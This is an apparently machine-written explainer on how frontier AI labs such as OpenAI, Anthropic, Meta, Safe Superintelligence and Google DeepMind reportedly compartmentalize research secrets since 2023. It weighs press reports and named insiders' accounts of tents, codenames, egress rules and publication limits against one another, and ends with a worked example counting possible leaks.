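# Compartmentalization measures reported at frontier AI labs since 2023

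## What compartmentalization is and how to judge reports of it

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing information inside an organisation so that each person can reach only some of it. Intelligence services have long worked this way. Since 2023, the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI systems, have adopted parts of the practice, according to the companies themselves, former staff and journalists. These are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that a rival or a foreign government could learn how they build their models, and an employee who understands a method can take that knowledge elsewhere without copying any files.

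Outsiders know little for certain about these measures, because a lab that fully explained its precautions would help anyone trying to get around them. The evidence is scattered across interview answers, anonymous complaints, policy documents and court filings. Interpreting it requires consistent terms and attention to who is making each claim.

### What a lab has to hide

A modern AI model is built from computing power, data and algorithms. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, includes among them new network designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main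 training run, and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run.

The methods are very valuable. The RAND team cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year ahead gets about 2.8 times as much out of the same chips (2^1.5, because a year contains one and a half halvings). Anthropic calls a design improvement that has the effect of extra computing power a "compute multiplier", as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*.

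Weights are the easier thing to guard. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* calls a finished model "a large file on a computer". A file of that size can be kept on a few servers, and a security team can watch the network's edge for transfers large enough to contain it. RAND's earlier study on weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by the attacker each should stop. The second level already rules out keeping weights on laptops.

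The same training recipe can exist as code, in an internal memo and in its inventors' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the memo or draw the recipe out of an inventor in conversation. Some of the smallest secrets are the hardest to protect. Amodei told Patel that some are "like a one line equation". Participants in a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 said that an overheard phone call or talk at a party could have given away the transformer, the network design underlying today's language models, before Google researchers published it in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that employees also change jobs, "bringing secrets with them".

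Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods lose their value as rivals discover them independently or find better ones, which can take anywhere from weeks to years. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

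The 20 experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the top danger to algorithmic secrets, meaning staff who are bribed, pressured, recruited or drawn into talking. The ranking is informed judgement rather than a count of thefts, but it explains why so much of the protection is against colleagues as well as hackers. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information.

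### The vocabulary

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets information only if their work requires it. An authorized holder of the information makes that decision, not the person asking, according to the official US definition in *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the national standards agency, NIST. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented lab, where Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data. Without the rule, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Under need-to-know, the other team's lead sends Chen only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data.

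Least privilege applies the same idea to accounts and software by giving each account only the permissions its task requires. A program that makes nightly backups needs permission to read files but not to delete them. Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* generally uses "need to know" for people and "least privilege" for processes, though NIST's definition of *least privilege* also covers human users. AI assistants have made the principle more pressing because an in-house coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material from a project the employee isn't cleared for. Security staff at frontier labs raised this risk with the RAND team.

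A tent is a named group of staff cleared for one project, and OpenAI's reported system is called information tenting. An engineer inside a tent can discuss the project with other members but has to change the subject when an outsider joins them. A codename, such as OpenAI's Strawberry, lets people refer to a project without describing it. In RAND's hypothetical lab, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, so a calendar entry that mentions ALPINE reveals nothing about the recipe to someone who doesn't know what the word stands for.

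Deny-by-default egress is a network rule that blocks every outgoing connection unless someone has approved it. For example, if a researcher's machine tries to upload a file to a public file-sharing site that isn't on the approved list, the connection fails. myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* reproduces the US wording from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which applies the rule to incoming traffic as well.

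Two-party authorization prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action without a second person's approval. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a weights file to a new server must file a request, and the copying starts only after a colleague approves it. The NIST text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

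A monorepo is roughly the opposite of a compartment. It is a single store that holds most of a company's code, and many engineers can usually read it. This is convenient, but unless the company adds finer controls, anyone with permission to work on one project can also see the others.

Compartments limit the damage from any one failure. If an attacker takes over Dr. Chen's account, the attacker gets only what Chen could open, which does not include the recipe. Compartments also reduce the number of people who hold the complete picture and could give it away. However, they slow research. Brundage warns that they leave fewer "eyeballs" on each problem, and the RAND team concedes that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict separation makes difficult.

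### Compartments, perimeter and outward secrecy

Press coverage tends to list compartmentalization together with other kinds of security precaution. SiliconANGLE (2025), describing OpenAI's security, listed project tents, fingerprint scans for lab access, deny-by-default networking and systems with no internet connection. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* has a similar list. Of these four measures, only the tents are meant to divide information among staff.

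Asking whom a measure keeps away from what helps distinguish compartmentalization from perimeter security. Compartmentalization keeps employees away from information their work does not require. Perimeter measures control what crosses the boundary of a building or network. For example, a fingerprint scanner at the entrance keeps strangers out and an egress rule stops files from leaving the network, but neither limits what an employee inside can read.

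Outward secrecy restricts what the lab and its staff tell the world, through publication limits, non-disclosure agreements and the threat of dismissal. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the alleged recipient was an external AI safety group. The firings are evidence of how OpenAI enforces outward secrecy, but not of how much the three employees could read inside the company or whether their work required it.

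Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort their recommended controls along similar lines. They put authorization lists, codewords and the monitoring of information flows between teams under compartmentalization, and network rules, biometric locks and the review of staff publications under other headings. Some tools can serve either purpose. A fingerprint reader at the front door controls entry to the building, but the same reader enforces a compartment when it is on a room that only one tent's members can enter. Non-disclosure agreements usually restrict what staff tell outsiders, but the RAND list includes agreements that cover a single compartment and forbid the signer to share its contents with colleagues in other compartments.

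A lab can be strict about one kind of security and lax about another. Fingerprint scanners and egress rules don't stop a researcher from leaving with a method in memory. Only a limit on what the researcher learned could help, so a report that a lab uses scanners does not show that it has compartments. Tents do little against a hacker who reaches the server where the weights are stored, so a report of a break-in does not show that a lab lacks compartments.

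### Five questions for every source

The first thing to check is whether the source is first-hand. An executive describing the company's own rules is in a position to know, as is an engineer describing what their login gave them access to. Many of the accounts in circulation are less direct. Maginative quoted the Financial Times on OpenAI, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarised the same Financial Times report, so the two count as one piece of reporting. That report relied on "several people close to" the company.

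A useful claim specifies the system, the group of people and the kind of information involved, so that someone could show it to be wrong. "Stricter controls on sensitive information", a phrase from OODA Loop, could describe almost any change of policy. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, contains a more specific claim, that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This could be checked against the permissions. First-hand accounts are not always specific. Amodei knew Anthropic's rules, but told Patel that he would keep the details to himself because they could help an adversary.

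Judging a report of compartmentalization requires knowing whether the source describes measures in use or only recommended or planned ones. Standards list what an organisation ought to do, and company policies often list what it intends to do. The NIST control on two-party authorization even leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in the actions it will cover. RAND's statement that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures is a supposition. The date of the source also matters, since a practice from 2023 may have lapsed or tightened by 2026.

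How much weight a report deserves also depends on the speaker's interests. A lab gains from looking secure to investors, customers and governments, and according to AsiaOne both OpenAI and Anthropic had plans for very large share offerings in late 2026. Former employees may have a grievance, and security firms have something to sell. Readers have little means of judging an anonymous source's motives. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight, as do points on which opponents agree. In the Reuters story, OpenAI and one of the five people describing its lapses both said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, which is stronger evidence than the company's word alone.

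Finally, it matters whether anyone has tested the compartments. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes something close to a test, carried out with Anthropic's model. It tested the perimeter first, so its value as evidence about compartments depends on how much the researchers could read once they were inside. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would bring outside researchers into a "security sprint", but that is still a promise. A lack of known leaks proves little, because someone can memorize a method and take it elsewhere without setting off an alarm.

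### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 2023: Nevo and colleagues publish an interim RAND report on securing model weights.
- August 2023: Amodei tells Patel that Anthropic restricts knowledge of its compute multipliers.
- 2024: Nevo and colleagues publish the final version of their report.
- January 2025: The Chinese start-up DeepSeek releases a rival model, and OpenAI speeds up its security overhaul, by OODA Loop's summary.
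- July 2025: SiliconANGLE and other outlets describe OpenAI's tents.
- 20 July 2026: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues publish RAND's study of algorithmic secrets.
- August 2026: OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source in AsiaOne.
- 18 September 2026: Deutscher reports that outside researchers reached an OpenAI code repository.
- 1 October 2026: Washenko reports the firing of three OpenAI employees.
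- 13 October 2026: The US Justice Department announces the arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device, as AsiaOne recounts.
- 2 November 2026: OpenAI announces its security sprint, according to EconoTimes.
- 3 November 2026: Reuters reports years of internal warnings about security at OpenAI, as EconoTimes notes.

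## Press reports of information tents and codenamed projects

The most detailed press account of compartmentalization inside an AI lab is a Financial Times report on OpenAI from early July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the newspaper spoke to several unnamed people close to the company. The longer summaries of the report mention no internal document, so the account seems to be based on these people's statements and a short comment from OpenAI.

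Other outlets then repeated it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* and Design & Reuse all covered the same measures. So did Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, and Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. SiliconANGLE, Maginative and OODA Loop bring the count to nine articles, and the true number is probably in the dozens. The longer articles add commentary but no new sources inside OpenAI, so all nine rely on the same few anonymous people.

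The repetition does help readers infer what the original said, since a detail that several outlets share was very probably in it. A writer may have added any detail that appears in only one outlet.

### Tents and the rule about talking

Under the tent system, employees see a project's material only after someone has "read them in", the intelligence services' term for letting a person in on a secret. SiliconANGLE describes restrictions on sharing code, data and conversations between teams. Gülen writes that the policy covers sensitive algorithms and new products. This is compartmentalization in the strict sense because it restricts access among OpenAI's own employees. The retellings do not state how many tents there are, who decides on admission, or what happens to employees' access when they change projects.

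Sources dispute how much of OpenAI's code is compartmentalized. People familiar with the company told Reuters in 2026 that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, while OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, tightly controlled repositories, as AsiaOne reported. Both statements can be true if some tents had their own repositories and other projects shared one.

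The report's one detailed example is o1, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry and released in September 2024. Maginative writes that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in communal office spaces, and that everyone else had to keep quiet or talk elsewhere. The Decoder writes that only colleagues with clearance could discuss the project with the people working on it. Taken literally, these are different rules. Under Maginative's wording, two cleared engineers could discuss o1 in the canteen within earshot of uncleared colleagues, which would defeat the purpose. Both outlets are probably paraphrasing the same instruction to check that a listener is cleared before talking about the project.

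This rule is the only measure in the report that deals directly with what people say to each other. Folder permissions can't stop a researcher from explaining a folder's contents over lunch, and the experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the top danger. The rule's weakness is that staff have to enforce it on themselves. No system records corridor conversations, so even OpenAI could not easily find out how often people broke it.

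### "Everything or nothing"

One of the newspaper's sources complained about the tents, saying, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." SiliconANGLE and Maginative both quote this remark.

With an all-or-nothing tent, a company has to choose between secrecy and speed. Suppose forty people are developing a new training method and sixty others each need one fact about it, such as how much memory the finished model will take up. Admitting the sixty means a hundred people know the whole method, while keeping them out leaves sixty people without a fact they need for their jobs. If the company can instead give each of the sixty only the fact they need, they can work and the full method stays with the original forty.

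OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction. According to SiliconANGLE, the same person added that OpenAI was gradually giving more staff access to the particular matters their work required, while still keeping them out of others. More employees get access this way, but each gets access to less, which is closer to need-to-know than the original tents were. Maginative also reports that the company refined the policy while keeping its principle. Neither report dates the change, so it is unclear whether the rigid version lasted weeks or most of a year.

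The complaint is fairly good evidence that the tents were real, because a rule that existed only on paper would not have gotten in anyone's way, and someone trying to make OpenAI look secure would have little reason to call the system clumsy. It is weaker evidence of how much the tents disrupted work. SiliconANGLE writes that they slowed development, City AM that they frustrated some teams, and Maginative that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. But the only person any of the three outlets quotes on the subject is the one who made this complaint, and that person might have worked in an unusually awkward position between two projects.

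### Offline computers, network rules, fingerprints and vetting

The report's remaining measures mostly protect against outsiders. OpenAI keeps some of its technology on "air-gapped" computers, which have no internet connection, according to the people who spoke to the newspaper. An intruder cannot reach these computers remotely, and a thief inside the building has to carry the data out physically. Anyone allowed to use one can still read whatever is on it, so the measure would divide staff only if OpenAI also limited who could use the computers. No such limit appears in the retellings of the report.

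SiliconANGLE lists deny-by-default egress among the "new measures" reported in July 2025, but OpenAI had described it publicly in June 2024. "We adopt a deny-by-default egress policy," the company wrote in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post about how it protects its research systems. This makes the network rule the best-supported item in the report. The match also makes the anonymous sources slightly more credible, but only slightly, because anyone could have read the post. The Decoder explains the rule as protection for model weights, which fits a perimeter measure.

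Fingerprint scanners are harder to classify because their effect depends on which doors they control. Maginative puts them at "certain office areas", SiliconANGLE at sensitive labs and Wilkins "around its offices". Maginative's and SiliconANGLE's descriptions suggest inner doors, which could separate colleagues from each other, but neither outlet connects a scanner to a particular tent. Scanners on inner doors could just as well admit every researcher and exclude only salespeople and caterers, in which case they would do little to keep one research team's methods from another.

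OpenAI also tightened physical security at its data centres. The Decoder mentions stricter entry rules, and Wilkins guesses that this means security guards. The measure protects the machines that store and run models, and has little to do with which researchers know which methods.

SiliconANGLE's summary describes OpenAI's staff vetting as "enhanced" but does not specify which checks the company added or which jobs they apply to. Vetting determines who joins the company, or perhaps who gets a sensitive post. It would restrict what staff may read only if the company used the results to decide whom to admit to a tent, which the retellings do not mention.

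Vetting also drew the most pointed criticism. City AM notes that many of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and that fears of espionage have led to awkward boardroom conversations. Design & Reuse mentions the same concern about xenophobia. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the concern applies to the company's checks without knowing their details.

Retellings usually end the list with two appointments. Dane Stuckey came from the data company Palantir to be OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, joined its board in 2024. Both appointments are public, so they don't depend on anonymous sources. They show that OpenAI was taking security seriously, and Nakasone certainly knows how compartments work, but they do not show that OpenAI built any.

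### OpenAI's comment and the DeepSeek explanation

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry. It added that the changes were not a response to any particular incident, according to The Decoder, City AM and Design & Reuse. In the comment as these outlets report it, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the tents, the offline computers or the scanners. OpenAI could have used the comment to dispute the description if it thought it badly wrong, so the lack of a denial mildly supports the report. But companies leave inaccurate stories about their security uncorrected for many reasons, and a story about strong security does OpenAI no harm.

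Most of the coverage explains the measures as a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose rival model came out in January 2025. OpenAI accused it of distillation, a technique in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to someone else's finished model and trains a new model on the answers. Distillation is a poor explanation for the tents because it requires only a customer's access to the product. A company can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions an account may ask or by looking for suspicious patterns of use. Keeping its engineers from learning about each other's work doesn't help, and neither do fingerprint scanners or offline computers.

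DeepSeek's success may have alarmed OpenAI's managers enough that they sped up work already under way. The dates support this reading, since Maginative places the first changes in the summer of 2024, about half a year before the DeepSeek release. Maginative also says that the release accelerated them. This reading is compatible with OpenAI's statement that no single incident prompted the measures.

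Wilkins proposes that OpenAI was instead responding to Meta, which had been recruiting OpenAI's researchers in the weeks before the report, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures. Tents make much more sense against this threat than against distillation, because they limit what departing researchers know. Meta's recruiting is unlikely to be why the tents began, since the o1 project ended months earlier, but it may explain why OpenAI kept them. Wilkins also mentions OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, signed about a month before the report, as a sign that the government might be pressing for stricter standards, but offers no evidence that it did.

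### How the retellings changed the story

The offline computers show how a detail can drift as it passes from one outlet to the next:

| Outlet | What has no internet connection |
|---|---|
| Maginative | OpenAI's most sensitive technology |
| SiliconANGLE | Portions of the company's infrastructure |
| The Decoder | Internal systems, unless they have approval to connect |
| City AM | The environments where staff develop sensitive projects |
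| Wilkins | The company's computers |

Maginative and SiliconANGLE plausibly describe a few systems as offline and the rest as subject to a strict network rule. The Decoder merges the two measures into one. Wilkins's later article describes the company's computers in general as cut off from the internet, which cannot be literally true of a business that answers questions from hundreds of millions of people online.

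City AM made two further changes. It reported that the o1 model is "now" under development in an offline environment, although OpenAI had released o1 ten months earlier. It also wrote that the tents wall off "even senior staff" from one another, but it gives no source for the phrase, and SiliconANGLE, The Decoder and Maginative report nothing like it. The detail would be important if true, because rank alone does not entitle anyone to information under a real need-to-know rule, and many companies that announce such a rule quietly exempt their managers.

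Wilkins also mentions security airlocks, comparing them to the double doors of an industrial cleanroom. The same three outlets do not mention them. The Financial Times may have reported the airlocks and the other summaries left them out, or "airlocks" may be a colourful description of doors with fingerprint readers. This uncertainty does not affect the reports about the tents, but one magazine's article is too little evidence to cite the airlocks as a reported security measure.

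### From Q* to Strawberry to o1

The history of the o1 project provides a partial check on the Financial Times, because other reporters had been following it since 2023.

The secret project first appeared in the press as Q* (pronounced "Q star"). In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two sources, that staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*). According to the same Reuters story, some at the company thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (South China Morning Post, *Before CEO Altman's firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*). The project's name and some insiders' belief that it was momentous were therefore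 public ten months before there was a product.

In mid-July 2024, Reuters reported that Q* had become Strawberry, in an article carried by The Star as *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. OpenAI may have changed the name because the old one had leaked, though Reuters does not say so. This time the reporters had better evidence, a recent internal OpenAI document that they had seen in May but could not date exactly. The document described how OpenAI planned to use Strawberry models for research. The models were to plan ahead and navigate the internet on their own to do what OpenAI called "deep research".

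In July 2024, a person familiar with the project told Reuters that how Strawberry worked was "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". This is the earliest press statement about who inside the company could know about o1. The Financial Times gave a consistent account in July 2025, but the two reports may not be independent, since neither named its sources and the same person could have spoken to both. The Reuters report is still useful support for the later one because it came before DeepSeek had given anyone a reason to talk about OpenAI's security.

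The document that Reuters saw fits the source's description, because it set out what Strawberry was supposed to make possible but not how it worked. A company would write its planning documents this way if it wanted many teams to prepare for a new kind of model but few people to learn how to build one. One document cannot prove that OpenAI had such a policy, though, because planning papers often leave out technical detail that their readers don't need.

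Two of Reuters' sources had nevertheless seen demonstrations earlier in 2024 of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*, which answered science and math questions that commercial models of the time could not. Four people had heard OpenAI privately tell developers and other outsiders that an advance in reasoning was coming. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI demonstrated a research project with new reasoning skills at an all-staff meeting in the week of the Reuters article. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting to Reuters but would not describe what was shown, and Reuters could not determine whether the project was Strawberry. If it was, every employee had the chance to learn that the project existed and roughly what it could do, and the company's internal secret was the method.

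Asked about Strawberry directly, OpenAI's spokesperson gave a general answer about research into new capabilities and did not address the project.

In August, Altman posted a picture of strawberries online. The Information connected the post to the project and suggested that Altman was being playful because "the word is out". Citing a person with direct knowledge, it also reported that OpenAI had shown the technology to US national security officials over the summer. OpenAI released the model on 12 September 2024, and *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) identified it as the one "known internally" as Strawberry. Bloomberg had already reported that a launch was expected that week.

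### What a codename proves

By launch day the press had obtained both of the project's names, its purpose, accounts of its demonstrations and the approximate release date. Whether the secrecy had failed depends on what OpenAI most wanted to protect, because a project has several layers of secrets. Rivals who learn that it exists know only that something is going on. If they learn what it can do, they know that the goal is achievable, which may persuade them to put more people on the same problem. If they learn the general approach, they know where to look, but they still have to run most of the experiments themselves unless they get the working recipe.

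The leaks reached the third of these layers. One of Reuters' sources said that Strawberry involved a special way of post-training, meaning the adjustment of a model after its main training run on huge amounts of text. A source also compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a method that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. The comparison would have been useful to a competent rival, but not enough to rebuild o1, because the Reuters article left out the choice of problems, the scoring of answers, the amount of computing power and the many failed variants that OpenAI had presumably tried.

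The leaks are consistent with a compartment that worked, but also with a company where hundreds of people knew the training recipe and none happened to give it to a reporter. Journalists want news that general readers can follow, which excludes a list of training settings. A rival's recruiter would ask different questions, and the answers would not appear in a newspaper.

The dates make the leaks even weaker evidence of whether the tents work. Reuters saw its document in May 2024, and the demonstrations of Q* took place before the July article, whereas Maginative dates OpenAI's first changes to that summer. Some of the material may therefore have leaked before OpenAI introduced the tents. Those leaks might even have been a reason for introducing them, although no outlet reports that. Tents also can't stop a person with clearance from talking to a journalist, and the source who called Strawberry's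 workings a secret within OpenAI may well have known them.

A codename alone is very weak evidence of compartmentalization, because technology companies give internal names to all sorts of products, often before marketing has chosen a public one. A codename becomes informative when a report also specifies who was allowed to know what it stood for. The Financial Times did this in outline for OpenAI's Strawberry, describing a cleared group and a rule about talking to everyone else.

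Details of an Anthropic model also became public before its launch without an insider leaking them. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that information about the unreleased model had been sitting in an unsecured data store. The magazine noted that larger companies, including Google, have accidentally left internal documents at public addresses, and that AI coding tools have made such mistakes easier to find because they can automatically search publicly reachable files and alert their user to a revealing file name. Compartments limit how much any one careless person can expose, but they don't protect a file that a cleared employee saves in a publicly accessible place.

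### Small teams at Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Press reports on the other labs are less detailed than the Financial Times report on OpenAI. The closest is an eyewitness account of Meta's TBD ("to be determined") Lab, which the company set up in 2025 to build its most advanced models. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, a technology reporter described walking through the lab's space, which is next to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's desk in an area that requires "privileged badge access", presumably keeping most Meta employees out.

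Unlike most reporting in this field, this account is first-hand and specific, but it covers only physical access. Sources does not report whether engineers elsewhere at Meta can read the unit's code or experimental results. The visit also showed a limit of guarded rooms, because the reporter saw whiteboards that might have held plans for the next model. The reporter could not make sense of them, "luckily for Meta", but a visitor with a background in AI research might have understood more.

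Meta's finance chief described the unit to investors as "few-dozen-people", according to The Star's *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025). In an interview that Sources published with its account, Zuckerberg said he wanted the smallest possible group of people "who can fit the whole thing in their heads at once", a reason unrelated to secrecy. Everyone in the group is supposed to understand everything, which is the opposite of compartmentalization. But the arrangement has much the same effect as a tent on the rest of Meta, because tens of thousands of employees outside the group don't know the whole project. It also concentrates the risk, since a rival who hires any one member of the group gets someone who knows all of it.

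Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has a reputation as the most secretive of the well-funded labs. In March 2025, Israel Hayom (2025) repeated Wall Street Journal reporting that interview candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, before entering the offices, which kept them from recording or transmitting anything. The company also discouraged its staff, then about 20 people, from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles, which presumably makes them harder for recruiters and spies to find. These measures keep outsiders from learning about the company but do not limit what employees can learn from one another.

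The little press reporting on SSI's internal workings suggests the opposite. In *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers*, the Israeli business newspaper Globes quotes an industry executive who knows the company as saying that it had no team leaders and that everyone worked on a common project, with "no real separation" between its offices in Tel Aviv and Palo Alto. The executive is unnamed and may not work there, and the remark is about organisation more than access to files. Still, it is believable for a company of that size. Twenty people who sit together and work on one model would find it very hard to keep secrets from each other and would gain little by trying. Tents become useful when a company is so large that most of its employees have no part in its most valuable project, and Israel Hayom puts OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a thousand employees each.

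### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Press reports have not firmly established what different employees at Anthropic are allowed to know. The Fortune report concerns material that was publicly accessible online, and the better evidence of internal limits comes from the company's chief executive. The absence of leaks about the rules could mean that Anthropic's staff are discreet, that the rules are unremarkable, or that no reporter has taken an interest.

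There is more coverage of secrecy at Google DeepMind, all of it about what the lab tells the outside world. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the lab now held some papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release others at all, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models.

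This reporting is somewhat stronger than the account of OpenAI's tents. The number of witnesses is known, some of them still worked at the lab when they spoke, and a researcher whose paper was rejected or postponed could confirm or contradict the specific claim of a six-month delay. The sources also said the motive was to protect DeepMind's lead over its competitors. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision ended "an era of openness" and doubted that the lab would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Iris.ai builds AI tools for scientists, so it has a stake in research being free to read.

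A delay in publication does not restrict access inside the lab. During the six months, a DeepMind researcher can show the paper to colleagues, present it at an internal seminar or leave it in a shared folder, unless some other rule forbids it. The approvals may even lead more people to read a paper early. There appears to be no press report of DeepMind keeping a researcher from seeing a colleague's work. Such limits would not be surprising, though, because a lab that has begun to worry about what competitors learn from its papers has an obvious reason to worry about what departing employees learn from their colleagues.

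## What named insiders have said

The people who described OpenAI's tents to the Financial Times did so anonymously. A few insiders have put their names to accounts of who knows what inside a lab, so colleagues can contradict them and a false statement could damage their reputations. They aren't necessarily neutral, though, and Dario Amodei runs the company whose precautions he describes. Calvin French-Owen and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both former OpenAI employees, know the company only as it was when they left.

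### Amodei on compute multipliers

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked how Anthropic had kept the design of its Claude models from leaking when competitors had been less successful. Amodei declined to comment on the competitors. He said that Anthropic tells people about a given compute multiplier only if they need to know, so very few people could leak all of these secrets, though a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence services and resistance cells organise themselves and urged other AI companies to do the same.

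The claim is fairly precise, and a former Anthropic researcher who had known every multiplier without needing to could contradict it. But Amodei gave no numbers and did not say who decides who needs to know, or whether the limits cover files and code as well as conversation. His description could fit a company that locks its repositories, or one that does little more than tell staff to keep certain projects out of open chat channels.

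Amodei added that Anthropic had introduced the measures "over the last few months", more than two years after he and his co-founders left OpenAI. Anyone who had learned a multiplier before 2023 still knew it, so the small group who could leak everything may have included early employees who no longer needed the information.

Patel then asked whether Anthropic could stop a determined state from stealing the weights of Claude 2, its newest model at the time. Amodei answered that if the theft were a state's top priority, "They would succeed." Anthropic wanted an attack to cost more than training an equivalent model, but he conceded that it had not reached that point. An executive who only wanted to reassure customers would not have said this, which makes the rest of his account more believable. Still, Amodei risked little by admitting it, because he had just said that Anthropic's security was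 far better than that of most 150-person companies, and few people would expect a company of that size to hold off an intelligence service. The admission was also about weights, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic was keeping its methods secret.

Amodei tied the need for compartments to company size. He told Patel that if everyone at a 1,000-person company knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, according to Fortune, and 2,500 by February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By his reasoning, Anthropic needs compartments far more now than it did in 2023, but his description of them dates from that year.

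### What Amodei has said since

Amodei spoke about theft again at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, at an event that The Singju Post (2025) dates to March 2025. In the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he warned of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought those people "may be succeeding".

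He made these remarks while asking the US government to help AI companies defend themselves, so this time he had a reason to stress the danger. On Anthropic's own protections, he said only that it was doing "various things" and that its responsible scaling plan, a written policy, included security measures. He said thieves might be succeeding against American AI companies in general, and a thief can be someone with clearance, so his remarks don't mean that Anthropic's compartments had failed. But he evidently did not think the companies' own precautions were enough.

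In 2023 he had given Patel a reason why labs reveal so little about this. Companies can compete openly over safety research and use it to attract recruits, he said, but they have to do much of their security work quietly. He hoped people would instead judge companies by their visible leaks. That is a poor test by his own reasoning, because he had just pointed out that attackers may steal things and use them silently.

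Anthropic seems to be much more open with its staff about other matters. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, describes how Amodei discussed his thinking freely on Slack, even as the company grew, and trusted employees to keep it confidential. This is compatible with what he told Patel, because a chief executive can tell everyone the company's strategy while only a few people know a training recipe.

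### A worked example

To illustrate what a rule like Anthropic's can achieve, suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 10 secrets. If every employee knows every secret, there are 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 possible leaks, counting each secret once for each person who could leak it.

Suppose the lab has ten secrets and clears 15 different people for each, while 5 senior researchers know all ten because they have to combine them in one model. Counting each person paired with each secret they know, the 150 specialists account for 150 pairs and the senior researchers for 5 × 10 = 50, for a total of 200.

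| | Everyone knows everything | Compartments | Compartments, but three secrets are in an open document store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-secret pairs | 10,000 | 200 | 3,140 |
| People who could leak everything | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| People who could leak something | 1,000 | 155 | 1,000 |

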